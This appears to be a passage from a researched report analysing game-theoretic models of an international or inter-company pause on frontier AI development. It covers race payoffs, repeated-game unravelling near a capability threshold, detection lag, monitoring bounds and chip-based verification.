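This suggests that a pause would be easier to keep once one party was clearly ahead, but only if the follower knows it is behind and cannot leap ahead. The follower may not know, because AI companies keep their best models to themselves. Self-improvement might also let a follower with a better method overtake the leader within months. In the 1983 model, the possibility of leapfrogging is enough to keep the follower in the race.

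Hostility can also keep a follower in the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a capable and very hostile follower takes the risk while still behind.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race can continue even when both parties expect to lose by it. Two parties can each deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI) worth V. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the leader keeps most of its value while the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each party D. The payoffs are:

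- Leading: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Following: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a party compares them. Leading beats following once V is above a preemption threshold:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

But the leader expects an overall gain only if V is above a second, survival threshold, which rises with D:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The "suicide region" is the range V_P < V < V_S. In this range, a party that expects its rival to deploy does better to deploy first, although it expects to lose by doing so. For S below one half, the region exists whenever D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). If the loser gets nothing, the region exists with any risk of a costly catastrophe. The inequality printed in Tan's paper is different and doesn't follow from the two thresholds.

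Suppose S is 0, π is 80%, I is 10, D is 1,000 and V is 100. Then leading is worth −130 and following is worth −200. If the harm from the catastrophe (D) doubles, the payoffs fall to −330 and −400, so leading is still better by 70. Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone and that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work.

This leaves out the outcome where nobody deploys, which is worth 0 to both. Tan excludes it by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. Suppose instead that the rival will hold back with probability p if the other party does. In the example, waiting is better than leading if p is above 35%. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 17.5%. So once the rival might hold back, the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, and greater harm makes a pause easier to sustain.

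When the loser gets nothing, the suicide region is exactly the range in which enough trust would make waiting the better choice, as in the stag hunt. Tan's result is a good reason to fear a failed pause, but little reason not to attempt one.

The model also implies that making AI safer during a pause could make cheating more tempting. If safety work raised π from 80% to 95%, the survival threshold in the example would fall from 262.5 to about 63. A lone defector could then expect to gain 35 from an AGI worth 100, even if the rival could be trusted completely.

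Trust is also harder to establish if each party thinks it is the more careful one. Tan calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium" and cites several heads of AI companies who have justified racing this way. If a party puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the trust it needs in the example rises from 35% to 57%.

In Tan's account, monitoring helps while the rival is far from being able to deploy. But a party that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

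### Timelines and profits along the way

Tan contrasts this race with the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), where two countries can still choose whether to race. Each picks either a baseline pace or a faster one with less effort spent on reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so cooperation means a slower race. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the first-mover advantage, though both countries may still accelerate.

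Abraham and colleagues also consider beliefs about timelines and the returns from incremental progress before AGI. These returns can make racing attractive long before the final prize does. Suppose racing earns a company 5 units a year until the threshold, and crossing it is worth −20 after accounting for the danger. At a discount rate of 10%, racing is worth about 23 if the threshold is ten years away, but about −8 if it is two years away. The nearer threshold leaves less time to earn profits and brings the expected loss closer.

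A company that thinks the last step isn't worth the risk would therefore find it easier to hold back near the threshold, contrary to the report's main claim. But it would also have good reason to delay pausing until then, and it might find it hard to stop at the last moment.

### Should the follower pause first?

If the follower is going to lose, it might prefer to lose to a careful winner. It could pause first and prove that it has paused, which could give the leader time to make its AI safer.

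The worked model from the previous section shows when it makes sense for the follower to pause. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if both race. If the follower's pause leads the leader to cut the risk to 15%, the follower gains by pausing if its chance of winning was below 25%. If the leader cuts the risk to 5%, the follower gains if its chance of winning was below 75%. But if the leader continues at full speed and the risk stays at 20%, pausing never helps the follower.

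The follower must also prefer the leader's victory to a catastrophe, and must not expect a second-best AI to be worth much. The leader will slow down only if it can see that the follower's pause is real and expects to stay ahead if the follower starts again.

These conditions are hard to meet near the self-improvement threshold. A sudden jump in capability could erase the leader's margin before the leader noticed that the follower had resumed. A few months might also be too short to make the AI much safer, in which case the follower would have given up its chance of winning for little added safety. A laggard that still sees a chance to overtake will keep racing, as in the Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues.

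### Does the winner take all?

All of these models depend on how much better it is to come first. The argument for a lasting advantage is that each generation of AI could speed up work on the next. Suppose each generation takes half as long to build as the one before: 12 months, then 6, 3 and 1.5. A leader with a six-month head start is half a generation ahead when it finishes its first generation, and more than two generations ahead when it finishes its fourth. It might then turn that lead into economic and military superiority, and use that superiority to stop the follower from catching up.

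*Against racing to AGI* questions several steps of this argument. There may be no single level of capability that brings dominance. A leader might need to be many levels ahead, and pushing the frontier forward may be harder than catching up with it. A follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal that model. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote, observers generally rated AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale. Only level 5 keeps out the best-resourced states. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, and factories can't be built as fast as software can be copied.

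They add that a fast intelligence explosion, which could give one party a decisive lead, would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control of the AI. It might therefore leave no party with an advantage.

None of this is conclusive, as they acknowledge. Better security could stop theft, and AI could speed up factory construction. The doubts are most convincing against the idea that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive, and weaker if the lead keeps growing.

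Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the consequences with a payoff table. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for a joint pause. A joint race is worth 1 and pausing alone is worth 0. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but in this table it is still never worse than pausing, and it is better if the rival races, so a party with any doubt about its rival would race. Their case would be stronger if they also raised the payoff for pausing alone, since losing is less bad when the winner can't dominate. If that payoff rose above 1, pausing would be the better response to a rival that raced.

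The worked examples in this section change a good deal when the prize becomes less one-sided:

| Model and quantity | Strong winner-take-all belief | Weaker belief |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues: probability of disaster (2 teams, μ = 2, all capabilities known) | 42% at enmity 1 | 5% at enmity 0.1 |
| Tan: trust needed before waiting is better | 35% if the loser gets nothing | 4% if the loser gets 40% of the value |
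| Follower pauses first: highest chance of winning at which pausing pays (leader cuts the risk to 5%) | 12.5% if losing is worth −5 | 75% if losing is worth −1 |

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, lower enmity makes states more careful, and if a lead hardly affects who wins, no state cuts corners on safety. In a patent race, a good second prize gives evenly matched firms less reason to speed up, although it may also keep a follower from dropping out. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the first-mover advantage shrinks as B approaches A, so cooperation is stable at a lower level of perceived danger.

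The parties' behaviour depends on what they believe the winner would gain. Two governments that expected the winner to take everything would race as if that were true, even if a follower could catch up within months.

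## Repeated games: why cooperation can unravel near the end

Under a pause agreement, each party would decide every month or quarter whether to keep complying, knowing how the others had behaved so far. Economists call this a repeated game. Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that cheats now loses its rival's cooperation later. But the prospect of that loss deters cheating only if enough rounds remain for it to outweigh the gain from cheating, and near the self-improvement threshold there may be too few.

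### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose two parties play the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Under the grim trigger strategy, each pauses until someone races, and then races in every later round. Let d be the weight a party puts on the next round compared with this one. Impatience and any chance that the game will end before the next round both lower d.

If both parties keep pausing, each gets R now, dR from the next round, d²R from the one after, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A cheat gets T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

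T − R ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × (R − P)

The left side is what a cheat gains this round, and the right side is what it loses afterwards. If impatience plays no part and only the chance of the game ending matters, the largest temptation a party can resist is:

| Chance the game ends each round | d | Largest temptation, as a multiple of R − P |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 4 |
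| 40% | 0.60 | 1.5 |

A party would forgo a one-off gain of 5 × (R − P) if the chance of the game ending were 10%, but not if it were 20%. The prize and the danger are the same in both cases, so a shorter future is enough by itself to break a pause.

A round is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. A 40% chance of the game ending within a year is about 4% a month, so parties that can notice and respond to cheating within a month can resist a temptation of up to about 23 times the monthly value of R − P.

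### When the prize grows

The formula assumes constant payoffs, but the prize may be growing near the threshold. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) studied a similar problem in cartels in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*. In their model, firms keep prices high by threatening to compete forever if anyone undercuts. Demand varies randomly, and the firms see its level before they set prices.

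Suppose two firms keep prices high and each earn 10 in an ordinary period. A firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole market and gains about 10 more. If the price war that follows would cost it 15, it keeps its price high. In a boom each firm earns 20, so undercutting gains 20. The price war still costs 15, because this period's boom doesn't affect future demand, so the firms can no longer sustain the high price.

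The cartel can survive by lowering its price until each firm earns 15, at which point cheating is no longer worthwhile. A pause agreement might similarly survive by becoming a slowdown, since a party gains less from secretly racing ahead if its rival is still making progress. Rotemberg and Saloner found some support for their model in the price wars of American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, which happened when demand was high.

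Their result depends on booms being temporary and unpredictable. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington let firms expect demand to rise or fall. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but collusion is hardest to sustain in a recession, because firms would then lose little future profit in a price war.

Under the grim-trigger condition, whether a party cooperates depends heavily on what it expects from later rounds. With a 20% chance of the game ending each round, a party can resist a temptation of up to 4 times R − P. If the temptation is twice its usual size in this round only, the limit on the usual temptation falls to 2 times R − P. Without that doubling, the limit rises to about 7.3 if all the stakes grow by 10% a round, because there is more to lose later, and falls to about 2.6 if they shrink by 10% a round.

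A bigger prize therefore makes a pause harder to keep only if the value of continued cooperation doesn't grow as much. If pausing now lets both parties build the same technology more safely later, that value could grow along with the prize. If they expect someone to take the prize soon whatever they do, they are like colluding firms in a boom that expect a slump, with much to gain from cheating now and little future cooperation to lose.

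### Unravelling from a known last round

Suppose each round is a prisoner's dilemma and both parties know exactly which round will be the last. No later round remains in which to punish cheating, so both race in the last one. In the round before, each knows that the other will race next time whatever happens, so pausing earns no reward and both race then too. The same logic applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This reasoning is called backward induction, and the collapse of cooperation it produces is called unravelling.

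Oddly, a game that everyone knows will last exactly 100 rounds can't sustain a pause, while a game with a 5% chance of ending each round (see the table above) can sustain one against a large temptation, even though it lasts only 20 rounds on average.

A pause with a fixed expiry date would create a last round of this kind if the parties still faced a prisoner's dilemma when it expired. A pause that ended when certain safety conditions were met would have no announced end date, though the parties might see the end coming when the conditions were nearly met.

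The last round can be a point in a technology race rather than a fixed date. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models a leader that pays a laggard to stay out of the race. The leader's advantage grows while the laggard waits, until the laggard is so far behind that the leader can stop paying without starting a race. A laggard that expects this starts racing earlier, so the leader stops paying earlier still, and in some cases the parties never make the deal.

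### Ways out of the unravelling

Backward induction requires common knowledge of which round is last: both parties must know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible. AI developers are far from having such common knowledge, since they can't agree on whether the threshold has already been crossed.

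Some kinds of uncertainty about the last round don't help, though. If the parties agree that it will come within ten quarters, but don't know in which one, cooperation still unravels backward from the tenth. To avoid this, the parties must have no agreed outer limit, or each must be unsure what the other believes about the limit. As their estimates of the end date narrow, the chance of the game ending each round rises, which moves the parties down the table above.

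Reputation can also sustain cooperation, even when the last round is known. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying its rival's last move. If the other player is in fact selfish, it then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because the first time it cheats unprovoked, it reveals that it is selfish and cooperation ends for good.

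The number of rounds in which anyone cheats then has a limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 a round, mutual defection 0, cheating 1.5 and being cheated −1. The player with the reputation is certain to keep playing tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 7/q rounds remain. If q is 10%, this is 72 rounds, or 18 years of quarterly decisions, so the guarantee would not help parties that expect to reach the threshold within a few years.

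Cooperation may well last longer than the bounds guarantee, because they are loose. Even when q is close to 1, they don't guarantee cooperation in the last ten rounds, although Kreps and colleagues expect cheating only in the very last round. But a reputation still becomes less valuable as the time left to use it runs out.

A second version of their model is closer to the disagreement about AI risk. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, as it would in a stag hunt. Cooperation can then last until the final few rounds, though it isn't guaranteed to. This requires uncertainty about both players. If everyone knows that a particular player would gain by cheating, cooperation unravels however uncertain they are about the other. A pause agreement could therefore unravel if one government is known to dismiss the danger, even if its rival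 has a reputation for taking it seriously.

Cooperation also need not unravel if the last round has more than one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough game can then sustain almost any average payoff that leaves each player better off than it could guarantee for itself. Smith (1995) later identified the exact conditions needed in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*. The prisoner's dilemma fails them because its only equilibrium is for both players to defect, so they cannot reward earlier cooperation with a better last round or punish earlier defection with a worse one.

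A stag hunt has two equilibria, a joint pause and a joint race. Suppose the last round is the worked model's stag hunt at 20% risk, where a joint pause is worth 0 and a joint race −1.8. The round before is still a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating gains 0.5. The parties can agree to pause in the last round if nobody has cheated and to race if somebody has. Both parts of this plan are credible because both outcomes are equilibria. A party that cheated would gain 0.5 and then lose 1.8, so each party keeps to the pause in both rounds.

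Even a last round of chicken can help deter cheating in the round before it. In the worked model, a party that races while the other yields gets 0.5, and the one that yields gets −1.4. If the parties agree to toss a coin for who yields, each has an expected payoff of −0.45. A party that cheated in the round before would forfeit the toss and have to yield, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.95, more than the 0.5 it gained by cheating.

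Whether a pause unravels depends on the game the parties expect to face in the last round. If they expect crossing the threshold to be dangerous enough to make that round a stag hunt, the pause need not unravel as the end approaches. It still can, because parties that expect to race in the last round have no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that comes before it.

Another reason to be careful with these results is that Benoit and Krishna's theorem is about average payoffs over a long game, in which a few bad rounds at the end hardly matter. In a pause near the self-improvement threshold, the last few rounds could matter more than all the others combined.

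### Is pausing a dominated strategy?

A LessWrong contributor combines several of these ideas to argue that a pause is close to impossible. The contributor claims that pausing is dominated (never better than racing and sometimes worse) for any rational party, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. The contributor reasons that the game doesn't continue indefinitely, that nobody can verify compliance, and that racing minimises a party's worst possible regret, so uncertainty favours racing over caution.

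The first part assumes that crossing the threshold ends the game, because the winner's advantage is self-reinforcing. It claims that the threat of future punishment can work only if the game might go on forever. This is wrong, because the threat's strength depends on how much longer the parties expect the game to last each time they decide. A game with a constant 5% chance of ending each round is certain to end eventually, yet it can sustain a pause against a temptation of up to 19 times R − P.

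The writer's stronger point is that a party can choose to end the game by winning, whereas in the grim-trigger formula it ends by chance. Suppose a lasting pause is worth 10 to a party, a race after failed cheating is worth 4, and crossing the threshold first is worth 50. If one round of cheating succeeds with probability h, it is worth 50h + 4(1 − h), so the pause holds if h is below about 13%. If the danger of losing control lowers the value of crossing first to 20, the pause holds if h is below 37.5%. One round of cheating is unlikely to reach a distant threshold, but h could be well above either figure when the threshold is near. This is a good reason to expect trouble near the threshold, but it doesn't show that a pause must fail before then.

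In Stafford and Trager's model, the game ends when a discovery crosses a threshold, and the players don't know where that threshold is. Grim trigger can still keep a laggard out of the race if the leader shares some of its technology and each new discovery is sufficiently unlikely to cross the threshold.

On verification, the writer claimed that a secret programme can look exactly like ordinary research until it crosses the threshold. A commenter replied that the parties could restrict advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which are much harder to hide. The writer agreed that this would be stronger than monitoring software, but objected that a cap on computing power might miss a breakthrough that needed less.

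The regret argument is easier to test. Regret is the difference between what a party gets and the most it could have got, given what its rival did. The writer reasons that a party that can't estimate the probabilities should race, because it might miss an enormous prize by pausing and would have less to regret if it raced. But this doesn't make pausing dominated, because in a stag hunt pausing is the better choice whenever the rival pauses.

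The regret rule does not always favour racing either. In the worked model with a 20% risk, a party has a regret of 0.8 if it pauses while its rival races and 1 if it races while its rival pauses, so the rule favours pausing. If a party knows only that the risk is between 5% and 30%, its worst regret is 0.95 from pausing and 2 from racing, so the rule still favours pausing. It favours racing if the party knows the risk is below about 18%. The writer's conclusion comes from treating victory as a large reward and giving too little weight to the harm a victor might suffer. In a reply to a commenter, the writer accepted that the model assumes winning has a positive value.

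The last step is a form of unravelling in which each party knows that its rival is tempted, becomes surer that the rival is already cheating, and cheats first. The writer says that a party could rationally pause only if it were almost certain that its rival wasn't cheating. But in the one-shot stag hunt at a 20% risk, 44% confidence was enough to make pausing rational.

One of the writer's worries still applies. A pause holds back cautious parties but not those most willing to cut corners, so the party most likely to cross the threshold during a pause is also the least likely to do it safely.

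### A shared danger without a finish line

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how great a shared danger must be before it can lead competing firms to hold back. Each of two firms can choose any speed of development from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, separate from the self-improvement threshold, marks the highest capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

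The results depend on four quantities:

- a is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- b is the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than a, so both firms earn more if they advance together.
- g is the speed at which the safety threshold rises, between 0 and 1.
- The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the safety threshold as costly as it is under the actual risk, which may rise as the race goes on.

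"Pacing" means that level firms advance together at speed g and stay on the safety threshold. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait. The model has two cutoffs:

- **(1 − g)(a − b)** is the extra profit growth both firms would get by racing together instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is below this, pacing isn't worth it even jointly.
- **(1 − g)a** is the profit growth a leader gives up by slowing to speed g while its rival races. If the effective hazard is above this, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

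With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

Only the ratios between these rates matter. The example uses a discount rate of 3, so if firms discount future profits at 10% a year, one unit of time in the model is 30 years. The cutoffs are then disaster rates of about 1.7% and 3.3% a year. If capability raised profits ten times as fast, both cutoffs would be ten times as high. The cutoffs are this high partly because the firms in the model care only about their profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else, or about their own lives, would accept a pause at a lower risk.

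Fudenberg and Koh's example has an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle range. When the firms are level on the safety threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit and racing about 0.345. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can make the other do so. Suppose one firm has a small lead and slows down to let the other catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing at once. If the rival paces after catching up, the leader gets about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to pace. The required probability is much lower than in the one-shot stag hunt because the leader can start racing again if the rival doesn't pace.

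Higher danger supports restraint here because each firm knows that a disaster would ruin its rival too. Threats can help the firms choose pacing when the hazard is in the middle range, where grim trigger works. They can't produce pacing when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, because a firm that races from the safety threshold can then guarantee itself more than it would ever get from pacing.

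Faster safety progress also helps, because pacing then means giving up less growth. Suppose the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant 0.45. At g = 0.5, this is below the lower cutoff, so pacing can't last. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the same hazard rules out a permanent race.

A pause can still come too late. Models that already exceed the safety threshold remain dangerous while development stops, and the firms give up growth while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a 10% discount rate and the example's other values, firms that are level with each other will wait for safety to catch up if that takes less than about 3.7 years, and race if it would take longer. In this model, restraint is easier when the danger is higher, but gets harder as safety falls further behind.

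Backward induction can even favour restraint. In an earlier model from *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart and that disaster can strike only while some firm is still advancing. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too. Each firm can therefore stop at that level, confident that the other will follow, so neither goes further.

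This confidence depends on each firm believing that the other is rational. If a firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. By contrast, a little doubt about the rival's rationality made cooperation possible in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, because an irrational rival in that model might cooperate when a rational one wouldn't.

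*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models AI competition without a finish line, which is its main limitation for this subject. Profits rise smoothly with capability, and a firm that races gains a lead but never eliminates its rival. The rival can always race in response, so the threat of punishment remains. Each firm also sees the other's progress immediately, so a firm that cheats has no time to profit before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models.

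A winner-take-all threshold would change this. Near the lower cutoff, the two firms are almost indifferent between both pacing and both racing, so even a small chance of a decisive prize could lead them to race. Well above that cutoff, the prize would have to outweigh both the danger and the value of continued pacing. The model also assumes that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If a pause allowed them to speed up safety research, restraint would be worth more than in the model. However, a pause could slow safety research if that research needed access to the most advanced models.

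## Breakout time and detection lag

Breakout time is how long a secret defector needs to reach a decisive position. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it referred to how long Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb. Detection lag is the time between the start of a secret advance and its discovery. The rival must discover the advance within the response window, which is the breakout time minus the time the rival needs to act. If a defector needs twelve months and its rival needs two months to restart its own programme, the rival has ten months to find out.

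### Hidden models

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag to their model of two competing firms. Each firm keeps its newest model internal for a fixed time L before it deploys the model, profits from it and reveals it to its rival. Suppose both firms are pacing at speed g, the rate at which safety improves, and one secretly switches to the full speed of 1. Its rival keeps pacing until it detects the switch after time L, when the cheating firm has a lead of L × (1 − g). The lead is permanent because both firms then race at the same speed.

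How much the lag L matters depends on the effective hazard. If the hazard is below the lower of the model's two cutoffs, joint pacing fails however short the lag is. Between the cutoffs, joint pacing can last only if the lag is below a critical length. Above the upper cutoff, it can last at any lag, because a firm would lose by racing even if its rival never responded.

The critical lag rises steeply between the cutoffs. With the values used in the previous section and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, it works out as follows:

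| Disaster rate above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 1.6% a year | None |
| 1.7% a year | About 3 months |
| 2% a year | About 2.6 years |
| 3% a year | About 18 years |
| 3.4% a year | Any |

If every rate in the example, including the discount rate, were ten times as high, each lag would be a tenth as long. Fast detection matters most to firms that consider the danger only just serious enough to justify a slowdown. Even for them, it makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

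Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator like METR working inside the company. Quick monitoring also helps in their earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, because a firm that stops first loses only what its rival gains before noticing, so neither firm can win much by waiting for the other to stop.

The pacing model has a detection lag but no breakout time, because it has no finish line.

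### An agreement with a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to pause for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower cheats, its breakout time is how long it needs to catch up to the leader's frozen level of capability.

Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower relies heavily on diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows, and the follower must cover the last stretch with its own research. If that research has a constant speed, the catch-up time is

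T\* = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. Dividing T\* by the original lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. This equals about 2 when u is 3.9, so a follower that gets 80% of its progress from diffusion needs 12 months to make up a six-month gap.

The catch-up time then shrinks during the pause, even if everyone complies and the capability gap looks the same throughout. Both countries go on installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research, so the possible pace of research doubles once a year. A secret programme would therefore take 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

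A fixed standard for inspections can therefore become too slow as the pause goes on. Finding a secret programme within ten months is good enough at the start of the pause. If the follower started one a year into the pause and inspectors took ten months to find it, the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

### The two bounds on monitoring

Gan gives each country the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Survival is worth 1 and control of the technology is worth 4. Each country expects half the control unless one races alone. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

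- T (racing while the rival pauses) = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R (both pausing) = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- P (both racing) = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S (pausing while the rival races) = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If the rival discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries get P. Otherwise the cheat gets T. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of timely discovery reaches

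(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%

This gives the minimum rate at which inspectors must discover secret programmes. Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one during a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, the minimum is 0.032 a month, and at that rate inspectors would take an average of 31 months to discover a secret programme.

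The upper bound on m comes from the condition that monitoring must not take away more than the countries gain by pausing. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more to each than a joint race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The upper and lower bounds are equal when the window is 6.9 months long.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of a monitored pause | Better than racing (1.0)? |
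|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9, so cooperation cannot hold past that date. Inspectors could still deter cheating then, but inspections would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

In this model, countries can be deterred from cheating even when it would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that tried to break out would succeed 68% of the time. It holds back because the gain from success is small compared with the loss from discovery. Even if the countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to at the start of the pause, an attempt would succeed about half the time. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take about six times the minimum monitoring and cost more than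 three times what the pause is worth. The pause therefore depends on each government calculating its own interests correctly and believing that its rival will too.

Several changes move the end date:

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
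| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Gan's simulation suggests that matched safety research would cut the risk by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk of a joint pause raises R to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and gives both countries more reason to pay for inspections. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement doesn't actually fail at month 31.8, because the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

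In the last row, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it can rely on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between these two countries possible, at least at first.

The same formulas support the claim that restraint gets harder as the prize grows. If control of the technology is worth 5 instead of 4, T rises to 4.0, R to 2.95 and P to 1.3, and cooperation can last only until about month 14. They also support the counterargument that restraint gets easier as a joint race becomes more dangerous. If the prize stays at 4 and the danger of a joint race rises from 40% to 50%, cooperation can last until about month 28. When both the prize and the danger grow, the outcome depends on which grows faster.

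However, more danger helps sustain the pause only until the risk of disaster from a joint race reaches about 53%. Above that, P falls below S, and a country that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Fudenberg and Koh find that high risk sustains pacing at any lag because the firm that cheats fears the disaster. In Gan's model, the country that has to respond can fear it too, which makes cheating safer for the other country.

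### What the dates depend on

The dates are illustrations, as Gan says repeatedly. Three of the figures behind them are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and come from one of its scenarios: the six-month lead, the 12-month catch-up time, and the 18 months that AI takes to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Doubling the 18 months moves the end of the agreement only from month 18.9 to 19.1. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The example also fixes the leader's own breakout time at 12 months. If that shrinks as the leader gets more chips, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

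The risks in the payoffs are lower than those in the scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. When Gan uses the scenario's figures, the threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made a race survivable, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk from racing is only 28%, a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

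The most questionable assumption is that a country gains a decisive position by overtaking a rival that has paused. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but then slows down because it has no one ahead to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the end of the scale first. The follower's breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage, for example in a military confrontation.

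### Counting chips

To verify an agreement, inspectors have to check that each party uses its declared computing power only as the rules allow, and that nobody has a large undeclared supply. Both checks start with chips, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, only a few companies have enough of them for frontier work.

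The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Semafor describes it as a call by the group, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, for the United States and China to pause frontier research temporarily. In its scenario the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the plan, sets out three steps:

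- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Few companies design or make advanced chips, and all of them are within reach of one government or the other.
- They locate existing chips, using manufacturers' sales records and the visibility of giant data centres.
- They move all of these chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.

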